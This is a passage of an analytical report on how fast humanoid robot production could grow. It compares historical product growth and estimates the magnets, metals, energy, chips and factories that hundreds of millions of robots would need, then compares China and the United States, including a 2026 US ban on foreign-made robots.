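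American carmakers grew by an average of 46 percent a year from 1903 to 1916. Ford averaged 71 percent from 1908, when it launched the Model T, to 1916, and its output rose almost tenfold from 1909 to 1912. Tesla averaged 55 percent from 2013 to 2023. Its deliveries, as listed in YCharts' *Tesla Inc (TSLA)*, more than doubled only once after 2013, in 2018, so they offer little support for Todd's claim that Tesla more than doubled its output in many of its early years.

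Makers will probably ship 50,000 to 60,000 humanoids in 2026 by the narrower private counts. Four of the series were once at about that volume, and they grew at surprisingly similar rates over the next five years.

| Product | Starting output | Five years later | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, all makers | 63,500 in 1908 | 461,500 in 1913 | 7.3 |
| Ford cars | 69,762 in 1911 | 734,811 in 1916 | 10.5 |
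| Electric cars, world | 113,000 in 2012 | About 1 million in 2017 | About 9 |
| Tesla cars | 50,698 in 2015 | 499,647 in 2020 | 9.9 |

If humanoid output also rose tenfold every five years, from 60,000 in 2026, it would reach about 380,000 in 2030 and 3.8 million in 2035. Smart Analytics Global's forecast for 2030 is somewhat higher, at 500,000, and Bank of America's is 1.2 million, about three times the 380,000. Omdia's forecast for 2035 is lower, at 2.6 million, but even Roland Berger's lower scenario for that year is much higher, at 10 million.

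Humanoids have recently grown faster than this. Counterpoint's count is on course to more than triple in 2026. But one very fast year from a small base is poor evidence of later growth. Electric car sales multiplied by 2.5 in 2012, then grew by an average of about 55 percent a year over the next five years.

### Why some products grew faster than others

Smartphones spread so quickly partly because manufacturers already knew how to make phones. The research firm Ovum put smartphone sales at two million in 2002 and about ten million in 2003, according to *Mobile commerce*, a set of course slides from the University of North Dakota. IDC found that shipments in early 2003 were more than five times as high as a year before (LinuxDevices, *IDC notes 400% year-over-year smartphone market growth*). Even in 2008, only 139 million of the 1.22 billion phones sold were smartphones (Gartner, 2010). Phone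 makers could build smartphones in the factories they already had and sell them through the same shops to customers who already had network contracts.

Apple had never sold a phone before 2007, but it could hire contract manufacturers that already assembled electronics by the million. Fortune (2009) reported that iPhone sales grew 245 percent in 2008. Gartner counted 11.4 million iPhones sold that year, so Apple must have sold about 3.3 million in 2007. A robot maker can also hire a contract manufacturer, as Apptronik has done, but precision reducers and robot hands are harder to buy than screens and memory chips were for Apple's manufacturers.

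The early car industry had to create much of its supply base as it grew. By 1916 the United States had 231 car makers and 800 parts companies, according to a congressman's speech reproduced by Automobile and American Life (2017). The country also had 25,924 dealers and about 36,000 garages and machine shops for 3.5 million cars and trucks, or roughly one repair business for every hundred vehicles. At that rate, a million robots would need about 10,000 repair businesses. A fleet concentrated in large factories would need fewer, but one spread across homes might need at least that many.

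Falling prices also helped Model T sales grow. The car cost about $950 in 1908 and $300 in 1924, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Cost and Production of Ford Vehicles, 1908-1924*. Ford's *TBT* (2022) puts first-year output at 10,660 and total sales by 1927 at more than 15 million. The Model T was useful from the day it left the factory, and the first smartphones could all make calls, though their software was poor by later standards. Most humanoids sold so far can't do the work their makers eventually want them to do, so their period of fastest growth may not have begun. A software breakthrough could bring a sudden rush of orders, though suppliers would still need time to meet them.

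Electric cars replaced a product that people already bought by the tens of millions, and carmakers could reuse most of the car. Electric cars still needed cheaper batteries, public chargers and a lot of government money. Battery costs fell from $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2008 to $485 in 2012. By then, the governments in an international electric-vehicle group had spent over $8.7 billion. The IEA attributes the growth of electric cars in China to more than a decade of purchase incentives, chargers and strict limits on registering other cars.

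Sales can fall sharply when that support ends. US electric car sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 45 percent lower than a year earlier, after tax credits expired, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. In New Zealand, electric car sales fell 70 percent in 2024 after the government ended a discount. Humanoid makers also rely heavily on public-sector buyers, and they don't have millions of customers waiting to replace an older model.

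The Chinese company BYD shows how fast a carmaker can grow when it has factories, batteries and demand at home. Its sales of electric cars and plug-in hybrids rose roughly tenfold in two years, from about 190,000 in 2020 to nearly 1.9 million in 2022. BYD had made batteries since the 1990s and cars since 2003, and it stopped making purely petrol-driven cars in 2022. XPeng and Tesla hope to repeat this growth with robots, but neither yet makes a scarce robot part in large numbers, as BYD did with batteries.

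Industrial robots are the most similar to humanoids in their parts and customers, and they grew the slowest. Denain and Rivière's doubling time of eight years means growth of only 9 percent a year. A robot arm is usually part of a larger workstation that engineers have to design, program and fence off for one job, and this often costs more than the arm. A robot that could learn a new job from software alone would avoid much of that work. If every customer still needs months of engineering, humanoid sales could grow more like sales of robot arms than sales of electric cars.

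Production of small military drones grew the fastest. Ukrainian officials say the country's manufacturers made a few thousand drones in 2022 and roughly two million in 2024. Most were simple quadcopters that cost a few hundred dollars, with motors, cameras and batteries from Chinese suppliers that already served hobbyists worldwide. The army also needed a constant supply, since an attack drone usually flies only one mission. Wartime demand can overcome many ordinary obstacles to production, but a quadcopter is much easier to make than a humanoid because it has only four small motors and no gears.

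### Products that stalled

Most of these products are famous because they succeeded. The Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled scooter, sold poorly even though its maker had also prepared for enormous demand. In 2001 its inventor, Dean Kamen, expected to be making 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. The company sold only about 140,000 before it stopped production in 2020, equal to 14 weeks' output at the rate Kamen expected. The machine worked, but it was expensive, many cities restricted its use on pavements, and few people needed one.

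3D televisions failed after shipments had grown quickly. Makers shipped around 40 million in 2012, about two years after the first big launches, because they could add the feature to sets they already made. Viewers lost interest, and the last large brands dropped 3D in 2017. The rising shipments showed that factories could make the product, but not that people would keep using it. Similarly, demand for humanoids bought for stage shows may not last.

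Handheld computers lost their market to smartphones, a better product. Shipments of handhelds with no phone or wireless connection fell by a third in 2006, to 5.6 million, while smartphone shipments rose 63 percent to 64 million, according to Canalys' *64 million smart phones shipped worldwide in 2006* (2007). Forecasters were right that demand for pocket computers would grow, but customers bought smartphones instead of the older handhelds. If the sceptics are right about legs, customers could likewise choose a different kind of robot over humanoids.

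Tablet sales grew 55 percent in 2013 but only an estimated 11 percent in 2014, to 229 million, according to Gartner (2014). Gartner attributed the slowdown to new buyers choosing other devices and existing users keeping their tablets for longer. Robots that last longer would benefit their owners, but factories would sell fewer replacements.

Even the most successful products stop growing exponentially. People bought 968 million smartphones in 2013 (Gartner (2014)) and 1.2 billion in 2014 (Gartner (2015)), but Gartner (2018) recorded the first year-on-year fall at the end of 2017. American car output peaked at 4.5 million in 1929, fell by three-quarters in three years and did not pass that peak until 1949. Tesla's deliveries peaked at 1.81 million in 2023 and fell in both 2024 and 2025. Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q4 delivery results* (2026) attributes the decline to ageing models, stronger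 competition and damage to the brand.

Electric car sales grew in a nearly straight line from 2021 to 2025, rising by about 3.5 million every year, although in 2023 the IEA described them as exponential. That increase doubled sales in 2021 but raised them by only 20 percent in 2025, when they passed 20 million. Extending the 58 percent growth rate from 2022 would have given a 2025 forecast of about 40 million.

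### From growth rates to fleet dates

Suppose makers build 100,000 robots in 2026, as China's industry ministry expects, and output then grows by the same proportion, g, every year. After n more years:

total built = 100,000 × ((1 + g)^(n+1) − 1) ÷ g

If each robot lasts five years, the working fleet consists of the robots made in the last five years. The table shows the year in which each total would pass 300 million, and the output in the year the working fleet does.

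| Yearly growth in output | 300 million built | 300 million in use | Output in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2051 | 2053 | 119 million |
| 50% | 2044 | 2044 | 148 million |
| 58% (tenfold in five years) | 2042 | 2042 | 158 million |
| 100% (doubling) | 2037 | 2037 | 205 million |
| 300% (quadrupling) | 2032 | 2032 | 410 million |
| Same path as electric cars since 2012 | 2046 | 2053 | 69 million |

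If we start from Counterpoint's narrower count of about 54,000, these dates come roughly two years later at 30 percent growth and less than one year later if output doubles every year. The growth rate affects these dates far more than the disagreement over how many robots exist today.

Retirements make little difference while growth is fast, because nearly all the robots are new. They matter much more in the last row, which is probably the most realistic. In that row, annual robot output reaches 1 million in 2031, 10 million in 2036 and 20 million in 2039, then rises by 3.5 million a year, as electric car sales have recently done. Makers would have built 300 million robots by 2046, but it would take another seven years before 300 million were working at once.

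The fast rows probably overstate growth in their final years. If output doubled annually, makers would build 205 million robots in 2037, but a fleet of 300 million with a five-year life needs only 60 million replacements a year. Unless customers wanted a much larger fleet, more than two-thirds of the factories would soon be idle. Investors would probably foresee this and stop paying for new factories before then, which would slow growth earlier than the table assumes.

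Car fleets were easier to build up because cars lasted longer. The United States had 105,900 registered cars in 1906, according to FRED's *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States*, and 29.6 million in 1941, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900*. Registrations grew by about 17 percent a year over those 35 years, which included the Depression. When carmakers switched to war production, registrations fell by only 12 percent between 1941 and 1943. If robots lasted five years and their ages were evenly spread, a fleet would shrink by 40 percent in two years without new robots.

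Published targets and forecasts for earlier products have a mixed record. In 2013 the governments in the electric-vehicle group were aiming for 20 million electric cars on the road by 2020. The IEA's later figures imply that there were about 10 million by then, and the fleet passed 20 million in 2022, only two years late. Smartphone forecasters did better. The research firm ABI forecast 150 million sales for 2008 at a time when the market was only about a tenth of that size, and Gartner later counted 139 million. Forecasts of very fast growth can be right, at least for a product that established factories can make.

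### What 100 million robots by 2031 would require

Musk's lower forecast in May 2026 was at least 100 million humanoids in five years. Reading this generously as the end of 2031, and starting from 60,000 robots in 2026, output would have to multiply by about 4.2 every year:

60,000 + 250,000 + 1 million + 4.4 million + 18 million + 76 million = about 100 million

In 2031, factories would make nearly as many robots as the world makes cars, and about 1,270 times as many as in 2026. The four products that started from a similar size grew 7- to 11-fold in five years. Even from the ministry's starting figure of 100,000, output would still have to grow about 3.7-fold every year.

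The early years look difficult. Musk doesn't expect large-scale production of Optimus until about the last quarter of 2027, so other makers would have to account for much of the first quadrupling. The 18 million robots needed in 2030 are also more than Denain and Rivière think the supply of reducers could support, even after a surge in demand.

Android phones, one of the products in the first table, did grow about fourfold a year for five years. Gartner counted 640,500 in 2008 and 759 million in 2013, which is average growth of 4.1-fold a year. The 2008 figure was more than ten times today's humanoid output, even though it covered only the last few months of the year, when the first Android phone went on sale. From 2009, the first full year, growth averaged about 3.3-fold a year. Android is also an operating system, which Samsung, LG and others put on phones they would otherwise have sold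 with different software. Sales of all phones rose by less than half from 2008 to 2013. Robot software could spread as fast as Android did if factories were already making hundreds of millions of suitable robots a year, but they are not.

Ukraine's drone production grew several hundredfold in two years, from a smaller base. American heavy bomber output grew about fourfold a year from 1940 to 1944, but it started at 61 aircraft. Neither grew fourfold a year for five years from a base of tens of thousands a year, even with a government at war buying almost everything that factories could make.

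Musk expects unprecedented growth because of AI. EconoTimes reports that in January he predicted AI would surpass any individual person by the end of 2026 or 2027, and all of humanity by 2030 or 2031. AI that capable could make robots useful enough for customers to want 100 million of them, and it could help engineers design simpler joints and faster production lines. Robots might also help build more robots, but only about 1.3 million new ones would have been built by the end of 2028. By then, suppliers would need to be installing the machines for the 18 million robots due in 2030.

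## Materials, energy and factories for hundreds of millions of robots

A fleet of 500 million robots that each lasted five years would need 100 million replacements every year. In *The next commodity battleground*, an analysis for the commodity research firm CRU, Nikolic projects that output will reach that level in 2040 and 400 million a year by 2050 in a moderate scenario. Manufacturers could build that many only if suppliers had already solved the shortage of reducers and roller screws. Manufacturers would also need enough metal, electricity, chips and factory space. The metals in the robots' magnets would be the hardest of these to supply.

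### What one robot contains

Published weights for a typical humanoid range from about 60 to 80 kilograms, so 70 is a fair reference. Most of the frame is aluminium, which is light, while the parts that take the most wear are steel. In the research robot described in *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024), for example, the main components are mostly aluminium, but the gearbox and linkage are steel.

The ranges below for aluminium and copper come from Nikolic. Those for magnets come from Alden's *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, an article for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Nikolic treats steel and plastics as the remainder, so the split between them is a guess.

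| Input | Reference robot | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 21 kg | 17–25 kg |
| Steel | 18 kg | 10–25 kg |
| Battery | 2.3 kWh, about 12 kg | 0.7 kWh (AgiBot A2) to 2.3 kWh (Figure 03) |
| Plastics, electronics and other parts | 10 kg | 5–15 kg |
| Copper | 6 kg | 4–8 kg |
| Rare-earth magnets | 3 kg | 2–4.5 kg |
| Main processors | 1 or 2 | Figure 03 has 2 |

The magnets are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, and they let a small motor produce a lot of torque. Rare earths make up about 30 percent of their weight. Most of that is neodymium and praseodymium, with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep the magnets from weakening when they get hot.

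Estimates of magnet weight per robot differ mainly because robots have different gears. Alden estimates about 2 kilograms of magnets for designs with high gear ratios and about 4.5 kilograms for quasi-direct-drive designs, which are common in China and need bigger motors. The number of joints also affects the weight. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives up to 2 to 4 kilograms for a robot with more than 40 motors, and the research firm Adamas Intelligence expects about 4 kilograms in an advanced model.

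Some of the disagreement arises because some estimates give the weight of the rare earths alone and others give the weight of the finished magnets. Nikolic's 1 to 2 kilograms seems to cover only the rare earths, which would mean 3 to 7 kilograms of finished magnets.

### One hundred million robots a year

Multiplying the reference robot by 100 million gives:

2.3 kWh × 100 million = 230 GWh of batteries

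3 kg × 100 million = 300,000 tonnes of magnets

Robots would need roughly an eighth of the world's current battery output, which is about 2,000 GWh a year. They would also need more magnets than the world now makes. The Oregon Group, an investment research site, cites an Adamas forecast that magnet demand will nearly quadruple between 2024 and 2040, to more than 880,000 tonnes, which implies demand of about 220,000 tonnes in 2024.

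The next table ranks the inputs by how much supply would have to grow. The battery metal figures come from Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*, scaled down to 100 million robots. The world totals for steel, aluminium, plastics and chip wafers are round numbers.

| Input | Needed for 100 million robots | World output in a recent year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
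| Rare-earth magnets | 300,000 t | About 220,000 t | 136% |
| Dysprosium and terbium, as dysprosium | 5,300 t | 4,700 t | 112% |
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 85,000 t | 87,000 t | 97% |
| Advanced chip wafers | 1–2 million | About 12 million | 8–17% |
| Lithium and graphite | | | 13–14% |
| Battery cells | 230 GWh | 2,000 GWh | 12% |
| Cobalt | | | 8% |
| Nickel | | | 4% |
| Aluminium | 2.1 million t | About 73 million t | 3% |
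| Copper | 0.6 million t | 28 million t | 2% |
| Plastics | Up to 1 million t | Over 400 million t | 0.2% |
| Steel | 1.8 million t | About 1.9 billion t | 0.1% |

The dysprosium figure is the least certain in the table because robot makers don't disclose which grade of magnet they use. Alden calculates that using the next grade up or down would change the amount of heavy rare earths (dysprosium and terbium) by up to half.

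Battery demand could be several times higher if owners bought spare packs. Adamas estimates that a 2.3 kWh pack lasts about eight hours in mixed work and expects commercial users to keep more than one pack per robot. Three packs per robot would require 690 GWh, about a third of today's battery output. Robots that charge during breaks or work plugged in at a fixed bench would avoid most of this extra demand.

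Nikolic's estimate of 4 to 8 kilograms of battery metals per robot looks too high for one pack. The Oregon Group's totals for 63 million robots average 1.3 kilograms of nickel and 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per robot, and a pack this size contains only about a quarter of a kilogram of lithium.

A copper shortage would be only a small problem for robot makers. At 6 kilograms each, 100 million robots would use 600,000 tonnes, about as much as seven million electric cars, which contain an average of 83 kilograms each, according to S&P Global (2026). World demand is already due to rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, and nearly a quarter of the 2040 demand may go unmet, according to Mining Weekly's *AI to boost copper demand 50% by 2040* (2026). The robots would add about 6 percent to that shortage of 10 million tonnes. Robot makers would pay more for copper, like all other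 buyers, but they could easily afford it because each robot needs so little.

McKinsey similarly rates the supply risk as low for battery cells and motors but high for permanent magnets. It notes that Musk has already blamed magnet shortages for problems with Optimus production.

### How long new supply takes

A new mine usually takes longer to develop than anything else in the supply chain. Mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 took an average of 17.9 years from discovery, according to S&P Global (2026). Crux Investor gives an average of 16.3 years for mines opened over a longer period: 12.3 years for exploration and studies, 1.7 between the feasibility study and construction, and 2.3 for construction. A company that has already studied its deposit could therefore open a mine in about four years, if it gets its permits. In the United States, permitting can add five to ten years before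 construction, according to Gulf News' *Rare-earth push stalls*.

The ore then goes to a separation plant. Rare earths are so chemically similar that separating them takes dozens or hundreds of solvent stages, and heavy ones can need up to 40 times as many stages as light ones. Outside China, the wait for specialised equipment alone can last several years, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*, so three to five years to build a whole plant seems a reasonable guess.

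Magnet plants are quicker to build. MP Materials in Texas and Neo Performance Materials in Estonia both began production in 2025, two to three years after breaking ground. The largest new magnet plant on the IEA's list, planned by Vulcan Elements in the United States, would make about 7,000 tonnes in 2035. Supplying 100 million robots a year would take 43 plants of that size.

No one is yet building magnet plants on that scale outside China, which makes 94 percent of the strongest magnets. Existing and planned plants elsewhere would produce about 57,000 tonnes in 2035, enough for 19 million robots if robot makers bought all of it. IDTechEx, another research firm, expects world production to pass 300,000 tonnes by 2034, and 100 million robots would use all of it.

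World demand for the four magnet metals has doubled since 2015, growing about 7 percent a year. At that rate, magnet output would take about 12 years to grow from 220,000 tonnes to the 520,000 tonnes that today's users and the robots would need together. At 15 percent a year, it would take about six years.

Miners have good reason to be cautious, because the entire rare-earth market is worth only about $6.4 billion a year and a few large projects could flood it. Neodymium is also mined together with cerium and lanthanum, which sell for little. But selling 100 million robots a year at $20,000 each would bring in $2 trillion, and an industry that size could pay for its own mines in advance.

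Robot makers could also outbid other users of rare earths. Neodymium-praseodymium oxide sold for about $120 a kilogram in February 2026, assuming S&P Global's figure, printed as a price per kilogram, is actually per tonne. One robot needs about a kilogram, so tripling the price would add only about $240 to its cost. Companies that make loudspeakers and cheap appliances would switch to other magnets long before robot makers had to stop buying neodymium ones.

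### What substitutes cost in performance

The easiest change is to use less dysprosium and terbium. Manufacturers can spread the dysprosium along the boundaries between the magnet's crystals, where it is most effective, and often need less than half as much. Alden's figures already assume this saving. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), the technique is hard to copy outside China because only one company outside the country sells the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

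Some magnets need no heavy rare earths. They keep most of their strength but tolerate less heat, so a robot's joints might need breaks or better cooling. One large buyer has already dropped heavy rare earths from its specification, according to MP Materials' chief executive in S&P Global. Electric cars could free up a lot of supply by switching to these magnets too, because their motors run hotter and already use as much heavy rare earth as making 26 million robots a year would.

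Ferrite magnets are cheap and contain no rare earths, but they have about a tenth of the strength of neodymium magnets. Designers can make up for much of this by reshaping the motor, and Alden estimates that a ferrite motor has to be about 30 percent heavier for the same torque. If a robot carried 15 kilograms of motors, switching them all to ferrite would add 4.5 kilograms. The extra weight is tolerable in a hip but not in a finger. Since hands hold only a small part of a robot's magnets, using ferrite in the large joints could save most of the neodymium.

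Motors without permanent magnets suit robots less well than they suit cars. They need a constant current to maintain their magnetic field, so a robot standing still holding a box would drain its battery and heat its joints. Iron nitride magnets might match today's magnets without using rare earths, and Niron Magnetics is building a factory for them in Minnesota. But the IEA lists heat resistance, durability and large-scale production as unsolved problems.

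A higher gear ratio can cut the weight of magnets by about half, but it requires more precise reducers. A million Optimus robots would need six times the world's output of strain-wave gears, which makes it hard to accept Alden's argument that reducers don't hold back Western makers.

Recycling can't supply much material while production is growing fast. If output doubled every year and robots lasted five years, only 3 would wear out for every 100 built. Worn-out robots would also be hard to take apart. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Graveyard* counts 20 to 40 motors in each robot, increasingly in sealed units, and 1,000 to 3,000 fasteners. But once the fleet stopped growing, old robots could supply most of the magnet metal for new ones.

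Past shortages suggest that users of rare earths adapt. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers redesigned motors and other products, and Japan still uses nearly 30 percent less rare earth than it did then. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* forecasts a similar change in industrial robots, with output growing 15 percent in 2026 and magnet use only 9 percent, which implies that magnet use per robot would fall by about 5 percent.

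### Electricity

Todd puts the average draw of an Optimus at 0.3 kilowatts. For a fleet of 300 million working round the clock:

300 million × 0.3 kW × 8,760 hours = about 790 TWh a year

The world generates about 32,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year, and the fleet would use 2.5 percent of that. If each robot drew 0.5 kilowatts, Adamas's figure for intensive work, the fleet would use about 4 percent. World electricity use has recently grown by more than 790 TWh each year, and the fleet would take many years to build, so electricity generation is unlikely to limit production.

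Local grid connections could be more of a nuisance. A warehouse with 1,000 robots would draw about 300 kilowatts on average, but 2 megawatts if they all charged at once at Figure 03's rate. Staggering the charging would mostly avoid that peak.

Making the robots takes little electricity by comparison. Smelting aluminium takes roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so smelting enough for 100 million robots would take about 30 terawatt-hours.

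### Chips on board and in data centres

Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, which are typically 30 centimetres across. If a robot's main processor measures 400 square millimetres, about 140 would fit on a wafer, and perhaps 100 of them would work. At one processor per robot, 100 million robots would need a million wafers, or about 8 percent of the world's capacity for making advanced chips. Tesla's long-term target of ten million robots a year would need less than 1 percent, so the robots' own processors are a weak reason to build a chip factory. The small chips that control each joint use older processes and are easier to make.

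Data centres could need far more. Todd estimates that a person takes in or produces language at about 300 tokens (word fragments) a minute, and multiplies this by ten to allow for video. Each robot would then use 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost about $10 on OpenAI's most expensive model when Todd wrote. At that price, running 300 million robots round the clock would cost $26 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of the world's economic output. Todd expects algorithms to become about three times as efficient every year, which after six years would cut the cost to 1.4 cents an hour per robot, or $37 billion a year for the fleet.

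The data-centre hardware needed also varies widely, depending on how many robots can share an AI chip. If every robot needed its own large chip, and each chip drew one kilowatt including cooling, a fleet of 300 million would need 300 gigawatts. That is more than half of the 550 gigawatts that S&P Global's *Substantial Shortfall in Copper Supply Widens* (2026) forecasts for all data centres in 2040. If a wafer yields about 20 of these chips, supplying 100 million new robots a year would take five million wafers, over 40 percent of advanced chipmaking capacity. If 20 robots shared each chip, the fleet would need 15 gigawatts, and the new robots would take 2 percent of that capacity.

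Figure already runs its control software on the robot, and a robot that moves boxes shouldn't need a data centre to plan every step. Robots therefore look much more likely to share data-centre chips than to need one each. If makers wanted their robots to reason at length about unfamiliar jobs, they would face a shortage of chips, because they would be competing with every other user of AI.

### Factories, investment and workers

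Denain and Rivière put the factory space needed to make ten million robots a year at 110 million square feet. At that ratio, making 100 million a year would take 1.1 billion square feet, or about 100 square kilometres, a quarter more than the world's carmakers use. Ten factories of the size Tesla plans in Texas could make that many robots, as could 10,000 like UBTech's in Liuzhou. Todd notes that Tesla can build a very large factory in about two years.

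The cost is harder to estimate because no robot factory has yet run at high volume. Unitree spent 50 million yuan on buildings and equipment in 2025 and added about 6,000 humanoids, most of them small, to its yearly output. That gives a low estimate of roughly $1,200 for each robot of added yearly output. New car factories give a high estimate of very roughly $10,000 to $20,000 for each car of yearly capacity, including presses and paint shops that robots don't need.

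| Investment | Per robot of yearly capacity | For 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Robot factories, at Unitree's rate | $1,200 | $120 billion |
| Robot factories, at a car plant's rate | $10,000–20,000 | $1–2 trillion |
| Roller screws, if Xinjian's new plant can equip a million robots | $415 | $42 billion |
| Roller screws, if it makes only a million screws | $5,800 | $580 billion |
| Rare-earth mines, refineries and magnet plants | $1,200 | $120 billion |

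The last row is a rough extrapolation from the IEA's estimate that countries outside China need to invest $60 billion to meet their own 2035 demand for magnet metals, which is about 55,000 tonnes. Robots would need about 90,000 tonnes, nearly all of it from new plants. Building in China would be cheaper, since the IEA finds that refineries elsewhere cost from 20 percent to over 150 percent more.

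The rows total $300 billion to $2.7 trillion, excluding reducers, motors and chips. Around $1 trillion seems reasonable. The IEA expects the world to need $800 billion for copper, nickel, lithium and cobalt projects by 2035, so investors could raise a similar sum for robots over a decade if they were confident that customers would buy them.

Factories making 100 million robots a year would employ 400,000 to 1.2 million people at Denain and Rivière's staffing levels, or five million at the level Agility planned for its first factory. If each robot takes roughly 1,000 hours of work, including work at suppliers, mines and power companies, that output would need 50 million full-time workers, just over 1 percent of the world's labour force.

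### Physical limits and slow ones

None of these inputs is close to running out. The world's reserves of rare earths, the deposits that companies could profitably mine today, exceed 90 million tonnes of oxide. If the four magnet metals make up a fifth of that, they would supply 100 million robots a year for about 170 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that people have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon.

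The planet has enough raw materials for the ten billion robots Musk forecasts by 2040, but Adamas estimated in 2024 that they would require 186 times the world's annual magnet production. Magnet capacity would have to grow 93-fold for robots alone, and Adamas sees no realistic way to do that by 2040.

The main limit on supply is the time it takes to explore, get permits and build mines, so how much it matters depends on how fast robot output grows. If output rose tenfold every five years, as electric car sales did, it would pass 10 million a year in about 2037 and 100 million in about 2042. Mines on well-studied deposits would then be ready in time if companies started building them in the early 2030s. The 76 million robots that Musk's forecast implies for 2031 would need about 230,000 tonnes of magnets, slightly more than the world made in 2024. To supply them, most of the extra mines would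 have to be under construction by the end of 2029.

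## Whether China or the United States can build robots faster

China has most of the plants that make robot magnets and most of the companies that make humanoids. Chinese companies shipped at least 95 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to IDC and Smart Analytics Global. The United States has leading AI developers, wealthy investors and Tesla's production line at Fremont.

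Companies' existing plans and customers will mainly determine whether China or the United States makes more robots in 2030. Machine tools, materials and skilled workers would matter more in determining which country could expand production faster in an all-out effort, with a government willing to pay almost any price.

### China's advantage in parts

Nearly every humanoid's design is still changing, and Chinese robot makers can revise parts faster because their suppliers are nearby. Unitree and the screw maker Xinjian are both in Hangzhou, about an hour by fast train from AgiBot in Shanghai, and the reducer maker Leaderdrive is in nearby Suzhou. Another cluster, around Shenzhen, where UBTech is based, grew out of the consumer-electronics industry. When a finger joint fails a test, an engineer in either cluster can take it back to the supplier the same day. An American start-up that buys the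 same joint from China has to wait for shipping and customs every time it changes the design.

Chinese suppliers were also already selling parts to the electric-car industry. China builds about 70 percent of the world's electric cars, and CnTechPost reports that Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid industry to repeat the growth of its electric-car industry. McKinsey found that suppliers have little reason to build dedicated lines for humanoid parts while demand is so low. Suppliers that can rely on car orders in the meantime are much better able to wait for that demand to grow.

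China's government also supports the industry. In its economic plan for 2026 to 2030, it lists embodied AI among the industries it hopes will become new sources of growth, and state-owned companies have placed many of the early orders. Sheng Zhong of Morgan Stanley thinks national support for the field may be far greater in China than anywhere else. The bank considers some American companies leaders in design, but thinks China could catch up once the industry reaches mass production.

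China also has far more practice at automating factories. It accounts for more than half of the world's industrial-robot installations (Demaitre, 2026, *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*), which would be over 300,000 in 2025. The United States installed almost 38,500 (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). Few of those robots build humanoids, but the engineers who installed them know how to set up an automated line.

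### What a robot costs without Chinese parts

Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for one humanoid cost about $46,000 in 2025 from Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 from non-Chinese suppliers, according to the investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026). The lower figure matches Humanoid.guide's estimate for Tesla's Optimus, so both probably come from the same analysis of that robot. Suppliers made most humanoid parts in small batches in 2025, so American parts could cost much less at a million robots a year.

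The gap looks large even for 2025, since it implies that Chinese parts cost about 65 percent less than the alternatives on average. Humanoid.guide puts the saving at 30 to 70 percent for strain-wave reducers, and it should be smaller for processors and cameras, which sell at similar prices everywhere. McKinsey puts the parts of a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, so $130,000 is near the top of the range.

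If the gap stayed at $84,000 per robot, avoiding Chinese parts would add about $25 billion to the cost of making 300,000 robots, the low end of JPMorgan's forecast for American output in 2030. That is more than Tesla planned to invest in its whole business in 2026. Even with a much smaller gap, American makers would have to charge more for a robot that does the same work.

### What the United States and its allies have

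Nvidia, the American chip designer, makes processors that many humanoids use, including Chinese ones. In June 2026 it revealed a reference design, or template for other developers, with a Unitree body, according to Chan Ho-him's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report. Pairing an American computer with a Chinese body fairly reflects what each country does best at present. If better AI makes robots much more useful, American companies could win customers even with more expensive machines. But Chinese AI is improving quickly, and a robot maker can replace its software much faster than it can build a gear factory.

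By early May 2026, investors had put more venture capital into humanoids than in all of 2025, and about 46 percent of the 2026 money went to China, CnTechPost reported. Established companies differ more in how much they can spend. Unitree set out to raise 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million) in its stock-market listing, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO* (2026). At its planned rate for 2026, Tesla would spend more than that in three weeks on capital projects of all kinds.

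America's allies make many of the parts that American suppliers don't. Japan's Harmonic Drive leads the strain-wave market, and Germany's Schaeffler is preparing to mass-produce gears. South Korea's Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and wants its parts company, Hyundai Mobis, to supply the actuators for Atlas. Japan and Germany also make many of the best grinding machines. Demaitre reports that several foreign robot makers, including Japan's FANUC and Yaskawa, have expanded in the United States in recent years.

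### The American ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a security risk. Companies need FCC authorization to import, market or sell most electronic devices, and equipment on the list cannot get it. According to the law firm Steptoe, the ban covers networked robots that move along the ground, can work at a distance from their operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms). That includes humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse vehicles and many household robots.

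The ban does not cover fixed industrial arms or medical devices, nor cars and drones, which have their own rules. It also exempts robots that people already own and models that the FCC had authorized by 28 July. Unitree can therefore keep selling its current humanoids in the United States, but probably not its next ones. Makers can update the software of authorized robots until at least January 2029, but changing the hardware is harder. The FCC first allowed a hardware change in October, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots, apparently the same approval.

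A robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* explains that parts from allied countries don't count as domestic. A reducer from Japan therefore counts as foreign, just as one from China does.

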